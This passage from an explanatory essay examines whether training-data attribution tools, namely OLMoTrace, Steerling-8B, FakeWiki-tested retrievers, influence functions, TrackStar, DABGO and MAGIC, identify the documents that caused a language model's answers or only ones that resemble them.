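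- **Do influence estimates find causes?** If removing the top-ranked documents changes an answer no more than removing random or merely similar ones, the view that attribution explains loses its main method.
- **Can a few documents be the cause of an answer?** If a typical answer depends on thousands of documents, each with a tiny effect, then even a perfect estimate would not produce a list short enough to read.
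- **Can models report their own sources?** If developers can train them to do so accurately, a self-named source could be faithful as well as convincing.
- **Does source reputation distort those reports?** A model that learned from a forum and names an encyclopedia would make its error in the direction that readers are least likely to question.
- **Do readers judge answers better when they see sources?** If their confidence becomes no better justified, the sceptics are right that attribution only persuades. If it does, attribution is useful for checking, whether or not it explains anything.

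## Showing matching documents without claiming they caused the answer

Some people who build attribution tools accept the sceptics' point that a document can agree with an answer without having produced it. They still think the document is worth showing, because a reader can use it to judge the answer. If the encyclopedia article appears beneath "1887", the reader can check the date whether or not the model learned it from the forum.

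Under this middle view, developers don't have to retrain models or estimate influence. But the documents have to be useful for checking the answer, and readers must not mistake them for an account of where it came from. Ai2's OLMoTrace and Guide Labs' Steerling-8B both display training documents in this way, at least according to their builders' technical papers.

### How OLMoTrace finds its documents

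OLMoTrace looks for stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, it searches all of the training data, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues describe five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs in the training data and is not part of a longer match. A match cannot run on past the end of a sentence or line, or begin or end in the middle of a word.
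2. It keeps the rarest matches, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer. To measure rarity, it multiplies together the frequencies of the match's tokens in the training data. Long matches and uncommon words give the lowest products.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each match, choosing ten at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches into one highlighted passage, and merges excerpts that come from the same document.
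5. It ranks the documents by BM25, a standard formula for scoring how well a document fits a search query, and colours them by three levels of relevance.

Reading through trillions of tokens for every answer would make the first step far too slow, so Ai2 sorts the training text in advance. It lists every position in the training text in dictionary order of the text that follows. To find the longest match that starts at a given word in the answer, the program looks up where the text from that word onward would fall in this order. One of the two neighbouring entries must begin with the longest match, just as one of the words on either side of a missing dictionary entry shares the most opening letters with it. Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, using a machine without graphics processors. The three steps together took 4.46 seconds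 on average.

BM25 adds up a score for each word of the query:

BM25 score of a document = sum over the query's words of (rarity of the word × adjusted count of the word in the document)

A word has high rarity if few documents contain it. The adjusted count rises with each repetition of a word, but by less each time, and it is lower in long documents. With one common setting and a document of average length, a word counts as 1 if it appears once, 1.43 if it appears twice and 2.17 if it appears ten times, and the count never exceeds 2.5. OLMoTrace uses the user's prompt and the model's answer together as the query, and measures rarity only among the documents it has fetched.

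Suppose the model answers, "The Harrow Ness lighthouse opened in 1887." If no training document contains the whole sentence, the words "lighthouse opened in 1887" might match a page about a different lighthouse. BM25 would probably rank that page below any that mention Harrow Ness, but it could still appear in the list. If all three hundred posts and the encyclopedia article contained the sentence, OLMoTrace would fetch ten of the 301 at random, so the article would have about a 3 per cent chance of being included. In both cases, OLMoTrace selects and ranks documents without measuring how much each one influenced the model.

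Liu and colleagues also measured how relevant the documents were to the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 3. For an early version of the tool, a human expert gave the first document an average score of 1.90 and the top five an average of 1.43. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the same documents at 1.73 and 1.28 and mostly agreed with the expert about which were more relevant. The team then used GPT-4o's scores to tune the tool. GPT-4o scored the final version at 1.82 and 1.50, both higher than its scores for the early version. But these scores measure relevance, and a page about the lighthouse can be highly relevant without giving the year it opened.

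### What a match lets a reader check

Liu and colleagues warn that users should not interpret the documents as having "a causal effect" on the answer, or as "supporting evidence or citations" for it. The warning about causation follows from how OLMoTrace works. The tool uses the prompt, the answer and the training data, but not the model's parameters. If a person had typed the same answer, it would search for and rank documents in the same way.

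The second half is more surprising, because the first use Liu and colleagues suggest for the tool is fact-checking. In their example, a model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace finds the same words in its training data. The user can read the surrounding text and, for most pre-training documents, find the address of the original web page. This example is compatible with the warning if the reader decides whether the page is reliable and supports the claim, because the tool establishes only that the words match.

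Exact matching has a serious weakness as a way to check facts, even for a careful reader, because it favours documents that agree with the answer. Suppose the forum wrongly gave the year as 1887 and the encyclopedia correctly gave 1878. OLMoTrace would readily find posts containing "opened in 1887", but it would find the encyclopedia article only if the article shared some other rare phrase with the answer. The reader might then see ten documents that repeat the mistake and none that corrects it. Those documents may also be the source of the model's error, so the reader can't treat their agreement as an independent check.

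Liu and colleagues mention an alternative in Google's Gemini app, which highlights parts of an answer and shows similar results from Google Search. They consider it less useful for scientific exploration because search results are not the model's training data. But that doesn't matter to a reader checking a date, who needs a reliable source whether or not the model trained on it.

Restricting the search to training data makes more sense for other purposes. When a model wrote "I'm going on an adventure" in a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMoTrace found the phrase in fan fiction about hobbits. The match shows that the phrase was not new, even if the model learned it elsewhere. Developers can also use a match as a lead when they investigate an error, as Ai2 did when OLMo 2 misstated its knowledge cutoff.

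The paper is less cautious about a mathematical example. A model correctly solved a competition problem, and one step of its calculation, that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appeared word for word in the post-training data. Liu and colleagues say the tool helps people understand how models learned to do arithmetic. But the model could have calculated 210 itself, as it could have calculated the sum of 36 and 59. They justify using exact matches with a rule of thumb that documents with the same wording "are likely to be influential". That may often be true, but the paper does not test it.

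### Similar passages in Steerling-8B

Exact matching misses documents that state the same fact in other words. Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, matches documents by similar meaning instead. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Before the model predicts a word, a layer divides its internal state into about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 unnamed ones that the model developed during training, and a remainder.

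Madsen and colleagues describe how the company finds similar training text. A separate, smaller model first turned each of about 11 billion training passages into a list of 1,024 numbers. When Steerling-8B writes a passage, the program averages the model's internal states over it into a list of 4,096 numbers. A small neural network converts this list into the same 1,024-number form. A search then returns the training passages with the highest cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

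The company intended the search to find passages that Steerling-8B itself represents as similar to its output. According to Madsen and colleagues, this holds by construction if the same model encodes the training passages and makes the predictions. In the system they built, however, the smaller model encoded the passages, and the translation between the two models is learned and therefore approximate. The displayed similarity thus depends partly on how the smaller model represents the text.

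Madsen and colleagues tested the search with 1,000 passages taken from the index itself, and it returned the right passage in its top ten results 96.8 per cent of the time. This shows that compressing the index did little damage to the search. But the test skipped the translation from Steerling-8B's internal states, and it did not measure whether the passages support what the model wrote.

Their technical report, which the company announced in June 2026, states under the words "Similarity not causation" that they "do not claim training influence". They later call the search a "scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". Yet they introduce the same feature in stronger terms, as a way to find which training examples are "most influential" for an output.

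### What Guide Labs claimed at launch

Guide Labs had earlier made stronger claims. Its launch announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), called the model the first interpretable one that could trace any token it generates to its training data. The demonstration showed how the concepts in a passage were distributed across datasets such as ArXiv (research papers), Wikipedia, and FLAN (example instructions and answers). The company said this showed where in the training data "the model's knowledge originates".

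*Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024), an essay by Guide Labs' chief executive, updated in March 2026, credited Steerling-8B with "full training data traceability". It criticised attempts to explain finished models for producing "plausible-looking explanations". On the same day as the update, Guide Labs promised in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) to trace outputs to the "specific training documents that shaped" them. The method it described searches for the passages closest in meaning and gives a similarity score between 0 and 1.

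One example in that post shows an excerpt from a page about Abraham Lincoln, the 16th US president, beside the sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th US president." The two texts are about the same kind of fact, but a reader could not use the Lincoln excerpt to check the claim about Obama. Guide Labs concluded that the model's knowledge of presidents "emerges from" overlapping political coverage, historical analysis and comparative studies, but the similarity scores cannot establish that.

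As its main result, Guide Labs reported in the post that controlling Steerling-8B's concepts cut harmful responses from 80 to 29 per cent on a set of test prompts. This is evidence that changing the concepts changes what the model writes. It isn't evidence that the retrieved documents caused the harmful responses, because the company did not remove those documents from the training data and retrain the model.

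Between February and June, the company's description of the feature softened from tracing the origin of knowledge to finding similar text. In a June summary of their report, Madsen and colleagues referred to training data that an output resembles.

#### Critics and the company's replies

The day after the launch, adebayoj (2026), writing for the company, posted the announcement on the discussion site Hacker News as *Steerling-8B, a language model that can explain any token it generates*, and programmers raised several objections. When one commenter complained that most methods explain outputs without modelling what produced them, adebayoj replied that Steerling-8B could answer "what training data caused" an output.

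In the demonstration, a sentence about people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains was attributed 24 per cent to Wikipedia and 23 per cent to ArXiv. Another commenter asked whether this meant that those datasets contained the same concepts, or that the company had found the text from which the model produced the sentence. The company replied that it could find the text, but that its first release showed only similarities between concepts. The percentages therefore did not identify the sentence's source text.

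Percentages can mislead readers here because they look like shares of responsibility, and influence may not divide into shares. If either the forum or the encyclopedia would have been enough to teach a model the date, removing only one would hardly change the answer, so each would have an influence close to zero. Removing both might change the answer completely. If a display gave the forum 60 per cent and the encyclopedia 40, those percentages would not measure the effect of removing them.

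Another commenter suspected that the shares reflected little more than each dataset's style. The commenter argued that an ordinary model would produce something similar if given a list of datasets and asked to attribute its answer to them. Guide Labs could have addressed this by comparing its shares with guesses from a model that had never trained on those datasets, but the launch announcement contains no such comparison.

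Others asked what the attribution would show when the model was wrong. The company acknowledged that it had chosen examples without mistakes and promised to show how to trace errors. The March post included harmful outputs, such as instructions for making a smoke bomb, alongside similar documents, but it did not trace a false statement to a document that made the same mistake. That would have been a more useful test for someone checking facts.

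The most technical objection was that training a model to match labelled concepts might make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its predictions. The company answered this well by pointing out that the model adds up the concepts' contributions to produce the score for each possible word, so anyone with the model can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed. But this does not apply to the training documents because, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, the document scores, unlike the concept scores, do not come from the model's own computation.

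For more detailed attribution, the company pointed readers to an earlier project, *PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025), which presented models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters, built to show which training examples a prediction relies on. These models compute each prediction by combining a small number of learned prototypes, each of which stands for a group of similar training examples. Steerling-8B has no prototype layer, so PRISM is not evidence about its document search. One commenter pointed out that a prototype might represent a thousand documents when the display names only three. The company answered that a prototype stands in for training data that looks like it, which leaves open how much each document in the group mattered.

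### Testing whether similar documents contain the answer

On the middle view, the documents shown need not have influenced the answer, but they must support it. If they cover the right subject but lack the relevant fact, readers can't use them to check the answer. FakeWiki, the benchmark of invented articles in *DataDignity*, tests for this problem.

Li and colleagues had three language models write the articles, then removed near-duplicates and any title that might refer to something real. They trained the nine models and then asked them five short questions about each article. Besides paraphrases, the collection includes versions written only from the questions and answers, which present the same facts in new contexts. It also includes the anti-documents, which serve as decoys because they lack the correct facts.

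For Harrow Ness, a decoy might be an encyclopedia article that describes the lighthouse in detail but gives its opening year as 1878. A search by topic should rank it highly. In the benchmark, a method succeeds if its top ten candidates include the original or a variant that keeps the facts; decoys don't count.

Li and colleagues ran five of the eleven standard methods in two ways, using either the answer alone or the question and answer together. One of them, MinHash, measures overlap in wording, and the other four compare meaning. The table gives the five methods' success rates, in per cent, for plain questions on two of the larger models.

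| Method | Qwen3-8B, answer only | Qwen3-8B, question and answer | Llama-3.1-8B, answer only | Llama-3.1-8B, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SBERT-MiniLM | 28.4 | 39.7 | 3.7 | 28.9 |
| SBERT-MPNet | 25.5 | 38.1 | 3.6 | 29.1 |
| BGE-base | 30.8 | 43.1 | 4.3 | 33.3 |
| Contriever | 32.4 | 30.1 | 3.6 | 5.1 |

The eleventh method, which compares meaning using a model adapted to these articles, reached 17.4 per cent on Qwen3-8B and 16.9 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B.

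MinHash fails almost completely because it compares the overall wording of two texts, and a short answer shares very little with a whole article. OLMoTrace looks for shared phrases within documents, so it might not fail for the same reason. Including the question in the search usually helps, because an answer like "1887" contains very little text to match.

Li and colleagues' two methods did much better. The first, SteerFuse, combines a comparison of meaning with a measure of whether reading a document pushes the model's internal state towards the answer. It reached 76.4 per cent on Qwen3-8B and 57.8 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. The second, a ranking model trained to reject decoys, reached 78.1 and 76.7 per cent on the same models.

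Rewording the questions lowered the average success rates of both new methods and the best standard method. When questions approached the fact indirectly instead of plainly, the average over all nine models fell from 69.2 to 14.5 per cent for SteerFuse, from 77.2 to 17.7 per cent for the trained ranking model, and from 55.7 to 12.0 per cent for the best standard method. When unrelated words replaced many of the words in a question, SteerFuse did worse than the best standard method, with 30.5 per cent against 39.1. Some standard methods that searched with the answer alone improved under this change. BGE-base, for example, rose from 4.3 to 37.3 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B.

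These results count both for and against the middle view. They show that developers can build a display that separates documents supporting an answer from those that only resemble it much better than ordinary search does. But even for plain questions, the best method put no supporting document in its top ten for more than a fifth of answers. When it succeeded, the other nine might still have been decoys or irrelevant, and the reader would have to go through them.

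Li and colleagues also knew which article each question came from, so they could train the ranking model on 80 per cent of the articles and test it on the rest. Nobody has that information for billions of web pages, and FakeWiki is far smaller than the web. A display that searches real training data may therefore do worse, although facts that many pages repeat could be easier to find.

Li and colleagues keep their claims within the middle view, describing their methods as audit aids and cautioning that a high-ranking document is evidence of support, "not a definitive causal claim". Their scoring is a good reason for this caution. The training text included variants of the articles, apparently including the decoys. If a model learned the wrong year from a decoy and repeated it, the benchmark would still count the original article as the correct source.

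### Whether a disclaimer is enough

Liu and colleagues put their warning in their paper's limitations section, where few chatbot users are likely to see it. Accounts of the tool for a wider audience left it out. VentureBeat wrote that OLMoTrace shows "exactly where and how the model learned the information". The Decoder reported that users can tell whether a response comes from memorised knowledge, creative combination or "pure hallucination". A match can't show which of these it is, because a model can build a false sentence out of phrases that all occur in its training data, or state a learned fact in wording that doesn't appear there.

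Journalists went further than the paper, and so did one of its authors. In an interview for *Meet OLMoTrace*, Sophie Lebrecht of Ai2 said the tool shows "what is the source of that model's response". Other Ai2 researchers were more careful, telling GeekWire only that the model had probably drawn on the matching language.

Guide Labs' product labels similar training passages as explanations. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents a chatbot based on Steerling-8B with a panel called "Explanations". Under "Training Data explanations", the panel lists the training passages most similar to the chatbot's text. The announcement correctly describes these passages as similar, but a user would have to disregard the on-screen label to interpret the list in line with the technical report.

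This shows that the warning gets lost easily, even among people who know how the tools work, though proving that readers are misled would take experiments on readers. The design contributes to the problem, because displaying a list of documents drawn only from the model's training data beside its answer suggests that the answer came from them. A tool meant only for checking the answer would have little reason to leave out better documents that the model had never seen.

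A more accurate label would help more than a warning in a paper. OLMoTrace's results could be labelled "training documents with the same wording" and Steerling-8B's "similar training passages", since neither label implies a cause. But a label cannot fix a search that favours documents agreeing with the answer. The search would also need to look for documents that contradict the answer and include sources from outside the training data, and the display would need to mark the sentence that supports or contradicts the claim. Li and colleagues name marking the sentence as future work, since their methods find whole documents and leave readers to locate the relevant sentence.

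Developers could also let users search the training documents for matches to sentences the model did not write. Someone could type their own sentence about the lighthouse and see a list of documents that looks just as convincing as the list beneath the model's answer. That would show, more clearly than a disclaimer, that the list depends on the words and not on how the model came to write them.

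## Whether influence estimates find the documents that changed the answer

Unlike OLMoTrace's search for matching words, influence estimates depend on the model. They predict how an answer would change if the developer retrained the model without a particular document. Researchers can check these predictions by retraining a small model. Early results were poor, and recent ones are much better, though mostly under conditions far from those of an ordinary chatbot answer.

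### A formula in place of retraining

Leave-one-out retraining measures a document's influence directly. A researcher trains the model with and without the document, keeping the settings and starting parameters the same, and compares the loss on the answer. Scoring every document this way takes one extra training run per document, which is infeasible for a collection of billions.

Statisticians worked out a shortcut for simpler models decades ago, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) sets out the derivation, which uses the gradient and the Hessian of the loss. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The Hessian is a square table of the rates at which the gradient changes, so it describes how sharply the loss curves.

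Suppose training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss over n documents. Now give one document, z, a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises this instead:

average loss + ε × loss on z

Each document already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The rest follows in four steps:

1. At the old minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. Otherwise a small change in the parameters would lower the loss further.
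2. At the new minimum, the gradient of the whole new expression is zero, so the gradient of the average loss must equal −ε times the gradient of the loss on z.
3. Near the old minimum, the gradient of the average loss is roughly the Hessian, H, times the change in the parameters.
4. Combining the last two steps and setting ε to −1/n gives the change in the parameters when z disappears:

change in parameters ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × gradient of the loss on z

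Multiplying this change by the gradient of the loss on the answer gives the change in the answer's loss:

influence of z ≈ (1/n) × gradient on the answer × H⁻¹ × gradient on z

This is the influence-function estimate. The gradient on z measures how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss on that document. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts this gradient into an estimated change in the parameters, which is small where the other documents tightly constrain them. The gradient on the answer then determines how much that change affects the answer. Every term can be computed from the finished model, without retraining.

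### Removing one number from an average

A one-parameter model is enough to try out the formula. The model predicts the same number, m, for every example. Its training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss is half the squared error. The best m is the mean, 4.

The gradient of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian is 1 because the gradient increases by 1 when m does. The estimated change in m from removing 10 is therefore ¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5, which would lower the mean from 4 to 2.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the actual change is −2.

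Suppose the query is 2. With m at 4, the loss on it is half of 2², or 2, and the gradient is 4 − 2 = 2. The predicted change in loss is 2 × (−1.5) = −3. The actual change is −2, because the retrained model predicts 2 and its loss falls to zero. The estimate has the right sign, since training on 10 made the model worse at predicting 2, but it implies a loss of −1, and a squared error can't be negative.

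Two errors partly cancel here. The formula uses the curvature from all four numbers, although only three remain after the removal. Using three quarters of that curvature gives the correct shift, −1.5 ÷ 0.75 = −2. The formula also treats the loss as a straight line, although the curve flattens as m approaches 2. Both errors shrink when the removed example is a small part of the data. With a thousand numbers instead of four, the estimated shift in the mean would be 99.9 per cent of the true one.

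A single web page is a far smaller part of a language model's training data than that, so the size of the removal is not the main difficulty. A bigger problem is that the derivation assumes training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. Such assumptions rarely hold in modern deep learning, as Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* Another problem is the size of the Hessian, which would have 64 billion billion entries for a model with 8 billion parameters, so every practical method has to approximate it.

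### Fragile and unstable estimates

Basu and colleagues tested the formula on a network for classifying iris flowers, small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They ranked training examples by estimated influence and by the effect of retraining, then measured the rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Deeper networks also gave worse estimates, as their loss curved more sharply.

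These tests were fairly favorable to the formula, because the retraining started from the finished model's parameters and so probably stayed close to that model. The researchers found that even the retraining results were noisy on ImageNet, a very large image collection.

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, by Karthikeyan and Søgaard, compared influence scores between classifiers that differed only in their starting parameters. The classifiers were trained on about a thousand images of handwritten zeros and ones, and all were at least 95 per cent accurate. The rank correlation between two classifiers' influence-function scores was 0.014. Even for leave-one-out retraining, the quantity that influence functions are supposed to estimate, it was 0.037. The examples that mattered to one classifier were therefore almost no guide to those that mattered to the other.

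Some other methods were much steadier. One that adds up an example's effects at several points during training reached 0.830. But the steadiest methods in the paper were the worst at finding training examples that had been deliberately tampered with.

The problem may be less severe for facts than the handwriting task suggests. Leaving out one image from a thousand similar zeros and ones changes hardly anything, so much of the measured effect may be due to chance. A document that was a model's only source for a fact would probably have a more consistent effect. Both papers also studied classifiers much smaller than a language model. The papers give researchers good reason to check influence estimates before trusting them, but they do not establish how well today's methods work.

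### TrackStar and the 8-billion-parameter model

Chang and colleagues applied the approach at a much larger scale. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on two passes through C4, a public collection of English web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. For the largest model, they searched every passage it had trained on.

Their method, TrackStar, turns each passage and each answer into a list of numbers, G, and compares the two lists:

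G(z) = R^(−1/2) × P × (gradient of the loss on z ÷ √V)

score = cosine similarity between G(passage) and G(answer)

The calculation has five parts:

1. The program computes the gradient of the loss on the text, for every parameter except those that encode individual tokens.
2. It divides each number in the gradient by √V, the typical size of that number during training. This stops a few parameters with habitually large gradients from deciding the score.
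3. It multiplies the result by P, a table of random numbers, which compresses billions of numbers to 65,536 while roughly preserving the angles between gradients.
4. It applies R^(−1/2), a correction based on how gradients vary together across many texts. R stands in for the Hessian.
5. It scales every list to the same length, so that only its direction counts.

The influence function places an inverse Hessian between two gradients. TrackStar splits this correction evenly between the two gradients, so the researchers could process each passage once and reuse the stored result for every question. The stored results for C4 took up 87 terabytes.

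In the C4 search, R was computed with a weight of 99 per cent on the test questions and 1 per cent on the training passages, so features that all the questions share, such as the wording of the prompt, count for little. Scaling the gradients to equal length is a larger departure from the formula. Long irrelevant passages tend to rank highly without this scaling because their gradients are large, but the scaled score no longer estimates how much the loss would change and is useful only for ranking.

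#### Two ways to score a passage

The researchers tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, with prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". They searched for passages behind the correct answer even when the model would have got it wrong. The largest model got 1,592 of the facts wrong.

Another language model judged whether each passage supports the answer, meaning that it states the fact. A hand check of 200 judgements found that the model was wrong about 13 per cent of the passages it accepted and 11 per cent of those it rejected. A search scores 1 for a question if its first passage supports the answer, ½ if the first supporting passage comes second, ⅓ if third, and so on. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores over all questions.

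To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage the search had found and recorded the change in the probability of the answer. They averaged this change over the top ten passages for each fact. The table gives the results over all of C4 for the largest model. Gecko is a standard method that searches by similarity of meaning, and the two "gradient" rows are TrackStar with parts removed.

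| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with support in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Gradients, without R or equal length | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| Gradients, without R | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25, which doesn't use the model, was about twice as good as TrackStar at ranking passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much as BM25's. Someone who wants to check an answer would do better with BM25, which also takes less compute because it doesn't need the 8-billion-parameter model's gradients.

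In a separate search over 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the researchers already knew which sentences state each fact. One step of training on those sentences raised the probability by 0.52 per cent, compared with 0.90 per cent for the sentences TrackStar chose. So the sentences that state a fact were often not the ones that raised the probability most.

#### What the influential passages contain

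For facts that appear in C4 between a hundred and a thousand times, close to 40 per cent of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact. A further 40 per cent contained at least part of one of the names in the fact. Many of these could reasonably support a guess. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California who campaigned on Ethiopian human rights. For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam.

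Other passages are noise. For a question about the city where Cadillac was formed, the top result was a page about a gaming podcast. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of the word "Présent", one of the top passages repeated many times that an entry was available only in English and a few other languages. A long page can get a high score this way because its gradient sums over every token.

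The researchers also traced the 1,592 wrong answers, where attribution is most convincing as an explanation. TrackStar found a passage stating the model's answer for only 28.5 per cent of them, and many of those answers were not really wrong. For example, the model answered "actor" for Ricky Gervais where the answer key had "comedian". TrackStar also missed many supporting passages, so the true share could be higher. But the passages it found suggest that the model was often guessing from partial information, in which case there may be no mistaken document to show the reader.

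### What one extra training step can establish

Chang and colleagues used the extra step because retraining an 8-billion-parameter model without each passage was not feasible. The step is an intervention, so if the probability of the answer rises afterward, training on the passage caused the rise, which no measure of similarity can establish.

However, the step comes after the original training and adds a passage, whereas influence is defined by removing one. In the lighthouse example, the model gives 1887 a probability of 0.90. Suppose that one more step on either a forum post or the encyclopedia article raises this to 0.901. The test would then score the two sources equally, even though retraining without the forum lowers the probability to 0.05 and retraining without the article lowers it only to 0.89. The forum had its effect early in training, and by the end another post changes the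 probability as little as the article does.

A similar effect may have influenced the real results. For facts that C4 mentions more than ten thousand times, the share of influential passages that state the fact fell. Chang and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguous questions and partly to the possibility that the model had learned such facts early, which would make their gradients small by the end of training.

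A passage can also pass the test without having been in the training data. If someone wrote a new page about Harrow Ness today, one step of training on it could raise the probability of 1887 as much as an old forum post would. The Wikipedia sentences may be an example. They came from a separate dataset, and the models were trained on C4, which may or may not contain copies of them.

The comparison with BM25 is not quite even, either. TrackStar selects passages whose gradients align with the answer's gradient, and the test then adjusts the model along the passage's gradient. This probably accounts for part of TrackStar's lead over BM25, which doesn't use gradients. Using gradients doesn't guarantee success, though, since the simplest gradient method in the table achieved almost nothing.

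### DABGO and retraining from scratch

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, worked with models small enough to allow both the one-step test and retraining. Their method, DABGO, turns the question round. It makes two copies of the finished model and trains them briefly on the model's own answer, one to make the answer more likely and the other to make it less likely. It then compares the two copies' losses on every training passage:

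score of a passage = |loss under the first copy − loss under the second copy|

The method assumes that if learning the answer changes how well the model predicts a passage, then learning the passage probably affected the answer.

The researchers trained two models using GPT-2, an early and small design, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. The paper does not give the models' parameter counts. For four texts written by the book model, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 passages that each method ranked highest, at most 0.6 per cent of the training data, and retrained the model from scratch. Removing DABGO's passages raised the loss on the texts more than removing those chosen by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar.

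This is the right kind of evidence because it comes from removing the documents before training, but four texts are too few to estimate well how often the method fails. The book model had also learned so little English that its sentences are barely coherent.

The one-step results are harder to reconcile with those from C4. On the Wikipedia model, training on TrackStar's top ten passages changed the likelihood of the answer by 8.9 per cent on average, and training on ten random passages changed it by 8.8 per cent. BM25's passages changed it by 57 per cent and DABGO's by 77.7 per cent. TrackStar, which was well ahead of BM25 on C4, did no better here than random selection. The two studies differ in several ways. Berdoz and colleagues used much less training data, tested whole sentences that the model had written, and left out TrackStar's correction for features that the questions share. They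 also counted changes in either direction, so a passage that made the answer less likely scored as well as one that made it more likely, even though the direction matters a good deal to someone asking why the model gave the answer.

In one example, the Wikipedia model described ancient Rome as "centered on the city of Rome", and DABGO's top passage contained exactly those words. TrackStar's top passage was a list of rulers in the British Isles. DABGO's passage clearly looks better, but BM25 and OLMoTrace can also find shared wording, and the researchers did not retrain the Wikipedia model to test whether that passage had influenced the answer.

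DABGO requires two passes through the entire training data for each answer. Berdoz and colleagues call this impractical for models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

### MAGIC's near-exact estimates

The influence function goes wrong in large networks partly because it tries to reconstruct the effect of a document from the finished model alone. *MAGIC* avoids this by going back through the whole of training:

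1. The program trains the model with the order of the data and every other random choice fixed, saving enough information to recover its state at each step.
2. It calculates how the loss on the answer depends on the final parameters.
3. It moves back one training step and calculates how much each document in that step affected the loss, and how the loss depends on the parameters as they were before the step.
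4. It repeats this until it reaches the beginning, then adds up each document's effects.

This calculation gives the exact rate at which the answer's loss would change if a document were given slightly more or less weight during training. It doesn't require assuming that training reached a minimum or approximating an inverse Hessian.

To test the predictions, the researchers removed a random 1 per cent of the training examples and retrained the model, repeating this with many different subsets. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on example instructions and answers, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97, while older methods did no better than guessing. For a small image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for the older methods. They also tested a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters.

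MAGIC is less accurate when more data are removed, for instance 20 per cent. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows why. The influence function gave the exact rate of change there, and the error came from extending that rate to the complete removal of a quarter of the data. MAGIC would also predict −3.

MAGIC's other limitation is that each answer takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. For a single answer, this can still be less than the older methods need. But most of their computation is preparation that they can reuse for later answers, while MAGIC's total grows with each one. A developer who already suspected the Harrow Ness forum could retrain once without it, which would take less computation than MAGIC. The extra computation is justified when nobody knows which documents to suspect, because MAGIC scores every document at the same time.

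Both language-model tests covered only fine-tuning, so they measured the effects of a relatively small set of examples on a model that had already learned most of what it knew. If the lighthouse date came from pre-training, applying MAGIC to the fine-tuning data would not find its source. The method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data. One way to achieve this is to start the analysis a few hundred steps into training, but then the analysis cannot account for what the model learned before that point.

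#### Four estimates against 400 retrained models

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a free software library for attribution, compares MAGIC with three methods that need less compute. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on different subsets of the data, and checked each method's predictions for 50 test passages.

| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
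|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of training | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few saved points, with training treated as constant between them | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model and an approximate Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The finished model and compressed gradients | 0.184 |

The methods that use less computation are less accurate. TrackStar, the only method here that researchers have run over all of a large model's pre-training data, came last. The test is somewhat unfair to TrackStar because it adds up the scores of all the documents in a subset, and TrackStar discards the size of each document's effect when it scales everything to equal length. TrackStar might still rank the few most important documents near the top, but its score of 0.184 is weak support for claiming that the second document on a list mattered more than the tenth. The poor agreement between different families of methods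 is also less surprising if most of them are this far from the result of retraining.

Deng and colleagues studied the sources of such errors in methods that follow the course of training. Most formulas assume that training adjusts the parameters in proportion to the gradient, but in practice developers use AdamW, which rescales each parameter's adjustment and carries over momentum from earlier steps. For Llama 3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, correcting the formula for AdamW raised the rank correlation from 0.330 to 0.665 when training made very small adjustments. With adjustments twelve times as large, the corrected formula reached only 0.276.

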